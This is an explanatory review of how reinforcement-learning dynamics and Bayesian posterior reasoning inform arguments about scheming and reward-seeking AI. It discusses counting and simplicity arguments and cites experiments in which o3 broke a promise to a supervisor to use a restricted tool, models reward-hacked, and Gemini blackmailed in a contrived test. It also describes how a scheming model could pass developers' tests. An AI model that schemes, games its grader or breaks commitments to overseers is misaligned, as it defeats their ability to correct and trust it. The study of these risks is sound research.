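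### More varied training and reward-seeking

Reward-seeking, in which a model reasons about how to obtain reward and acts on that reasoning, is a trait of particular concern. *Physics of RL*, an online post, uses a toy model to study when training should favour it. In each training environment, the model being trained either seeks reward or relies on local skill, meaning habits that work in that environment. Both approaches can improve with training, and progress in one environment can carry over to others.

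Suppose reward-seeking earns more at first but is very rare. With a single environment, local skill may catch up before reward-seeking spreads. If reward-seeking carries over well between environments and local skill hardly does, each extra environment speeds up the spread of reward-seeking but leaves local skill improving at the same pace. With enough environments, reward-seeking spreads before local skill can catch up.

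That number rises as the starting probability of reward-seeking falls. The boundary is roughly a straight line on a log-log plot, so the required number of environments follows a power law. A simple Gibbs calculation gives a weaker dependence. If each environment adds the same amount to the log odds of reward-seeking, cutting the starting probability from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of environments needed. Under a power law with an exponent of −1, the number would rise a thousandfold.

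The toy model assumes how well each approach transfers, and the conclusion depends on that assumption. Some local skills, such as arithmetic, also work in many environments. If they transfer as well as reward-seeking does, adding environments gives reward-seeking no special advantage. The post recommends small language-model experiments to directly measure the gap in reward, the speed of learning and the amount of transfer.

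Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. The researchers tested it on several reinforcement-learning set-ups and models. They argue that such measurements give people a common basis for comparing and testing the still mostly qualitative arguments about how training changes traits.

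## What do arguments about misaligned AI borrow from the ideal picture?

A language model can give the same good answers in training whether it aims to help the user, to get a high score, or to gain power later. Since all three motives earn the same reward, some researchers use the prior to predict which one training will produce. They reason as if training drew a network from a Gibbs posterior, though they rarely say so.

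A model is scheming if it performs well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, for itself or for other AIs. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the degree that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. The grader may be a reward model in training, a test, or a monitor after release. A schemer usually seeks reward too while it is being graded, because a high score helps its plan.

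Reward-hacking means earning high reward through actions the designers did not intend, and it can happen without reward-seeking. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, gives the example of a program that spun its boat in circles in a racing game. The program had no concept of reward, so it was not reward-seeking. A model can also be reward-seeking without reward-hacking, for example if it could cheat on a coding test but doesn't because it expects the grader to notice.

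### Counting motives

*Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) examines an argument based on the number of possible goals. If doing well in training is a good way to gain power, almost any long-term goal gives a model a reason to do well. The goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific, so schemers seem to be the larger group among goal-directed models that score highly. Carlsmith put the probability of scheming at about 25 per cent for a goal-directed model that understands its own training and was trained with ordinary methods.

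Only some steps of this argument need a posterior:

| Step | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| The trained model has goals and understands its training | Facts about the trained network |
| Many different goals would earn high reward | The tasks and the reward |
| Some of those goals cause harm outside training | Facts about the trained network |
| Training picks among them by their number or simplicity | A posterior, or something close to it |
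| Schemers have most of the weight | The prior |

The first three steps show that good behaviour in training is weak evidence of good motives. This holds for a single network, regardless of how the developer found it. The claim that scheming is likely also requires the last two steps.

### Are schemers' goals simpler?

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, gave a version of the simplicity argument in his 2022 talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?* As Carlsmith describes it, Hubinger's toy analysis gives every candidate model the same knowledge of the world and the same planning procedure, so only their goals differ. A schemer can have any long-term goal, including a very simple one, whereas the intended goal might be as complicated as following instructions helpfully, harmlessly and honestly.

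Carlsmith suspects the difference in complexity is tiny. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters uses 1 per cent of them to represent 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. Each concept then takes about a million parameters, or a millionth of the model. A schemer wouldn't save even that much, because it also has to understand honesty to fake it. It could save only on the parameters that connect a concept to its motives. If the model has 2^50 concepts, 50 bits are enough to pick out any one of them. At one parameter per bit, a simpler goal saves at most about 50 parameters, one twenty-billionth of the total.

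Whether 50 parameters is a small saving depends on why training favours simplicity. Carlsmith is most convinced by the explanation that a simpler goal frees parameters for other uses, which raises reward. In that case the saving matters as a fraction of the network, and one twenty-billionth is negligible. But if the prior halves a model's probability for each extra bit, the size of the network doesn't matter, and a saving of 50 bits makes the simpler goal about 10^15 times as probable. The case for a large simplicity advantage therefore depends on the posterior much more than it first appears to.

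The same arithmetic can also make schemers less likely. They have to reason about why reward is useful and when to stop cooperating. If this reasoning takes 50 extra bits to encode, it cancels their advantage, as would a slight loss of reward. In a Gibbs posterior with β = 1, losing an average of 0.000035 per episode over a million episodes reduces a policy's probability by a factor of about 10^15. Developers could increase that loss, for example by putting models under more time pressure.

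Hubinger's toy analysis also assumes that a model's goal is separate from the rest of its algorithm. If a network's motives are spread across many habits and rules of thumb, it may have no single goal to compare with others by length.

### Would the same argument predict overfitting?

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected that a similar counting argument would prove that neural networks cannot generalise. Far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both the training data and new data, yet trained networks usually do well on new data. For 100 test images with two possible labels, only 5,051 of the roughly 10^30 labellings contain two errors or fewer. If all labellings were equally likely, a classifier would average about 50 errors, but the digit classifiers that Mingard and colleagues trained averaged about two.

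Hubinger replied that one should count the ways of implementing a function, such as settings of the weights, rather than the functions themselves. The guess-and-check experiments support him on this point, since randomly drawn networks that fitted the training data did far better than chance on new data.

The reply supports the method but not the conclusion about schemers, because nobody has measured how many weight settings produce a scheming language model and how many produce an honest one. Listing the goals that could motivate scheming only counts descriptions in English, which is no better than counting labellings. Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is strongest when it rests on its intuitive appeal, without a claim about SGD's preference for simplicity. In that form, it is a reason to take scheming seriously but doesn't show how likely scheming is.

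Success on test images is also weak evidence about a model's goals. A preference for simple functions helps a network predict because real patterns are often simple. But as Carlsmith notes, unless some moral realists are right, there is no true goal for a model's goal to match, so this explanation does not extend to goals.

### Does the route matter?

Hubinger considered training processes with low and high path dependence. When path dependence is low, separate runs produce much the same kind of model whatever happens early on, so it is enough to compare the possible final models by loss and simplicity. When it is high, early events affect which model results, so one has to follow the order in which abilities and goals appear. For example, a model might first learn a rough substitute for the intended goal. If it then learns how training works before training has corrected the substitute,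 it may start performing well in order to protect the substitute. Hubinger thought scheming was a serious risk in both cases.

Carlsmith points out that, with low path dependence, training should produce a hydrogen maximiser if "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, even if every task was about collecting gold coins. He doubts this odd prediction, partly because he doubts that the route training takes can be ignored. Strong pressure towards simplicity also weakens the motive for scheming, because playing along won't preserve a model's goal if training will keep simplifying it whatever the model does. Hubinger answers that a model might still play along on the chance that its own goal is the one that training favours. Carlsmith replies that a model which knows its goal is not the simplest has no such chance.

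If training is highly path dependent, SGD may need a series of tiny changes that each raise the reward to turn an ordinary model into a schemer, and a partly formed scheme might not raise it at all. Carlsmith takes this objection seriously but does not think it rules out the change, since evolution produced eyes in small steps.

The Gibbs posterior fits neither case exactly, because the path training takes has no effect on it, yet separate draws can still differ by chance. Low path dependence, in the sense that runs converge on one kind of model, also requires nearly all the posterior probability to lie on that kind of model.

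### The whole posterior or its most probable member?

In an online debate about whether a Bayesian learner could avoid deceptive models, a defender of the simplicity argument said that SGD is better modelled by the single most probable network (the MAP estimate) than by the full posterior. On that view, the danger arises if even one deceptive model behaves the same as the intended model in training and has a higher prior probability.

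The prediction can reverse depending on whether training is modelled as a random draw from the posterior or as selecting the most probable policy (the MAP estimate). Suppose one honest policy has a posterior weight of 4, and 10,000 different scheming policies have a weight of 1 each. The most probable policy is honest, but a random draw gives a schemer 99.96 per cent of the time. Swapping the labels reverses both results. Counting arguments therefore depend on training being something like a draw from the whole posterior, whereas comparing the simplest goal of each type works best for the MAP estimate.

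Results from image classifiers fit the view that SGD samples from the whole posterior better than the view that it always finds the most probable function. The networks that Mingard and colleagues trained on digits computed many different functions, but they would all have computed the same one if SGD always found the most probable. These were small networks on an easy task, however.

The critic and the defender also debated whether a deceptive model could recognise that it was in training. The critic proposed drawing the training environments from the same distribution as the real ones, so that no model could tell them apart. The defender thought no competitive system could be trained this way. The critic replied that the problem would then lie in assuming that the prior covers the real world, rather than in the difference between Bayesian learning and SGD. If so, even a perfect posterior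 sampler could produce a deceptive model.

### A simpler policy with a worse score

Elliott and colleagues describe another way to get a misaligned model, which does not need two policies to earn equal reward. They assume that the best policy is safe and treat any policy whose regret exceeds a chosen limit as misaligned. By the free energy formula, the posterior can prefer a misaligned policy if

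λ(intended) − λ(misaligned) > (n/log n) × extra regret

where λ is the local learning coefficient and n is the number of trajectories, or recorded episodes. If the gap in λ is 200 and the extra regret is 0.01, the misaligned policy stays ahead until about 250,000 trajectories. A gap of 200 is realistic for a small network, since the estimates for the mouse's corner-seeking and cheese-seeking policies differed by about that much. With an extra regret of 0.001, the misaligned policy would stay ahead for about three million trajectories.

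Elliott and colleagues suggest that a general habit of acquiring resources could be favoured in this way. Suppose that tailoring behaviour to 100 environments adds 5 to λ for each one, or 500 in total, while a single habit of gathering resources everywhere adds 300. The habit is then simpler, with a λ lower by 200, and can be more probable despite its lower reward. Reward models may have a similar problem if they learn that people prefer longer answers, which is simpler than learning what makes an answer good.

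The inequality leaves out the prior density, which can matter more than λ. With these numbers, the log odds in favour of the misaligned policy peak at about 1,780, at 20,000 trajectories. In the earlier example of two solutions with a million weights each, the prior alone shifted the log odds by 5,000. If a shift that large favoured the intended policy, the misaligned policy would never be more probable. Elliott and colleagues acknowledge that changing the prior can delay or remove such a transition.

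This argument also doesn't show that scheming is likely. A successful schemer has no extra regret in training, so the right-hand side is zero and more data never removes any advantage the schemer has. But if the schemer's λ is higher, the posterior increasingly favours the intended policy as n grows.

### From trajectories to compute

Elliott and colleagues connect the inequality to compute by analogy. They take n to be the number of trajectories used in SGD, or the batch size times the number of steps. A developer with more compute can use a larger n, so the same saving in complexity offsets less regret in the posterior.

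The analogy is weak because the same n can describe very different runs. About 250,000 trajectories are enough for 7,800 steps with batches of 32, or 970 steps with batches of 256. The posterior is the same for both runs, but at the same learning rate SGD takes eight times as many steps in the first and can move much further. Repeated passes over stored trajectories would remove any fixed relation between compute and n, since they add steps but no data.

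Reaching the critical n also doesn't guarantee that SGD can find the better policy. As with sparse parity, SGD could fail to find an intended policy whose intermediate steps earn no reward, even if that policy has most of the posterior probability. The figure of 250,000 is therefore a prediction about an ideal learner, and a real run could leave the misaligned policy much earlier or much later.

Elliott and colleagues draw a more modest lesson that holds despite these doubts. A developer who stops training too early may get a policy that follows a different rule from the final one, not a rough version of it as people often assume. The mouse's policy, for example, followed a different rule at each stage.

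### The behavioral selection model

The behavioral selection model explicitly combines reward and prior. It treats an AI as a mixture of cognitive patterns, which are computations that influence what the AI does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns whose actions earn reward. To predict which patterns will control the AI after release, one traces how each pattern's actions would affect its own chance of surviving training.

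Three kinds of motive do equally well in the basic version. Fitness-seekers aim at reward itself or something close to it, such as remaining in use. Schemers want a later result that requires them to survive training. The third kind is a patchwork of narrower motives, such as passing coding tests and flattering users, that together produce high reward. If the reward is flawed, the motives the developer intended do worse than all three, because they miss the reward available for unintended behaviour.

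In these arguments, the prior covers nearly every influence on a model's motives except reward. Simplicity might favour one general motive over a patchwork of motives. Counting arguments favour schemers over fitness-seekers, while speed favours fitness-seekers because they can skip reasoning about long-term plans. Pretraining favours habits found in human text, and written guidance for the model may make the intended motives especially salient.

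Some of the factors that arguments about misaligned AI place in the prior belong elsewhere in the Gibbs formula. If developers penalise long reasoning, speed affects reward and so belongs in the loss. A transformer's fixed depth limits how many steps it can compute in sequence, which restricts the policy class. Speed belongs in the prior only if SGD prefers faster computations among those that earn the same reward. A schemer's original goal might fade through disuse if it never affects behaviour in training. That effect depends on how long training lasts, so a fixed prior can't represent it.

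The stated advice for using the model is to sample predictions from something like the posterior instead of choosing whichever motive fits the reward best. Current language models often finish training without discovering cheats that would have raised their reward, so their starting habits still matter. Developers also test models and change the training when they dislike the results. For example, they might credibly offer a model high reward for harmful behaviour. A reward-seeker would accept, but a schemer that suspected a test would refuse, so this selection could leave the schemer in place.

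The model works poorly if each update depends heavily on the motives already present. It also leaves out how an AI might change its motives by reflecting on them or by sharing memories with other copies of itself. Those processes could matter more than reward.

### Does reinforcement learning produce reward-seekers?

To test whether a model follows its grader, Højmark and colleagues changed its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented articles and textbooks. In one set, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build lists in Python), while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses these preferences. The difference between the two copies' behaviour shows whose preference the model follows. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), the researchers'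 shorter account, explains that one copy would not be enough, because a model that switched to list comprehensions might only have inferred that users liked them too.

They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement-learning run without safety training. Across 14 coding tests, later versions sided with the grader more often. Preferences between the other authorities changed much less. In another test, the model promised a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, and then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often it broke the promise:

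| Version of o3 | Told that the grader rewards finishing | Told that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The method also worked on models with known tendencies. Training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to reward-hack raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points. The researchers also trained models to please users, the grader or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model showed the largest gap in favour of the authority it was trained to please.

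This is strong evidence that reward-seeking grew during one training run, but it doesn't show that the growth followed a posterior. Under the Gibbs formula, the ratio of two fixed policies' probabilities stays constant if one seeks reward, the other has the intended motive, and both earn exactly the same reward. The rise could mean that reward-seeking earned more on some tasks. It could also come from a lower λ, or from policy gradient's tendency to amplify whichever successful behaviour is already more common. Apollo Research's Trait Selection Decomposition might help separate these causes.

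The experiment doesn't test the counting argument either. A model that values reward for its own sake and one that uses reward to gain power would both follow the grader, so the experiment's measure doesn't distinguish them.

In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks, but did not find the effect. This counts against Meinke's view that models now fairly consistently become reward-seekers, though it doesn't refute the o3 result, since different developers trained the two models on different data.

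Reinforcement learning did change Olmo in a related way. *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3* reports that during pretraining, the model hardly ever mentioned that it might be taking a test. Such remarks became more common in supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates example answers, then dropped sharply when the developers trained it on pairs of better and worse answers. They rose again during reinforcement learning and roughly doubled with about three more weeks of it. This is compatible with the failed replication, because a model can notice a test without wanting to please the grader.

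### The stage before reinforcement learning

Earlier training seems to set many of the traits that matter for safety. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind report that supervised fine-tuning caused many of these traits in Gemini, Google's language model. They studied three that were already present after this stage alone: negative emotion, confusion about the date, and blackmail in a highly contrived test.

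Removing examples that showed an unwanted trait often failed to remove the trait. The date confusion and blackmail came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the example answers, while negative emotion depended less on it. Having a different teacher answer some small sets of prompts removed the trait, though deleting those prompts did not.

Sun, Conmy and Engels, in *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, found that data played a similar role in a seven-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3. Values related to safety became stronger during supervised fine-tuning and weaker during later training on pairs of answers. From the data, they could predict much of the change in this later stage before it began, with a rank correlation of 0.74 between predicted and actual changes.

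Given these results, counting all possible goals gives a poor prior for reinforcement learning. Before that training starts, the model has already picked up traits from its teacher, and these may be far more probable than their simplicity would suggest. This could help safety, because a developer who manages to train one well-behaved model can pass its traits on fairly easily, but hidden faults can spread in the same way.

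### How limited compute can help and harm

Under plain policy gradient, rare behaviours take much longer to spread than a Gibbs distribution implies. This delay helps if the rare behaviour is harmful. In Geodesic's example, a model learns to work honestly first and to cheat much later. A developer who stops training between these two points gets the honest model, and the interval between them is much longer in real training than in the ideal picture.

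The same slowness is harmful if the intended behaviour is the rare one. A training run with a fixed compute budget may then end with a model that still follows a simpler, unintended rule. More compute would help in this case, whereas in Geodesic's example it would eventually produce a model that cheats.

Limited exploration can also preserve behaviour learned early in training. A model penalised for an obvious cheat may never try a subtler one that would earn more reward. The developer then keeps an honest model to which the posterior would assign little probability, but its honesty may depend on never discovering that the subtler cheat works.
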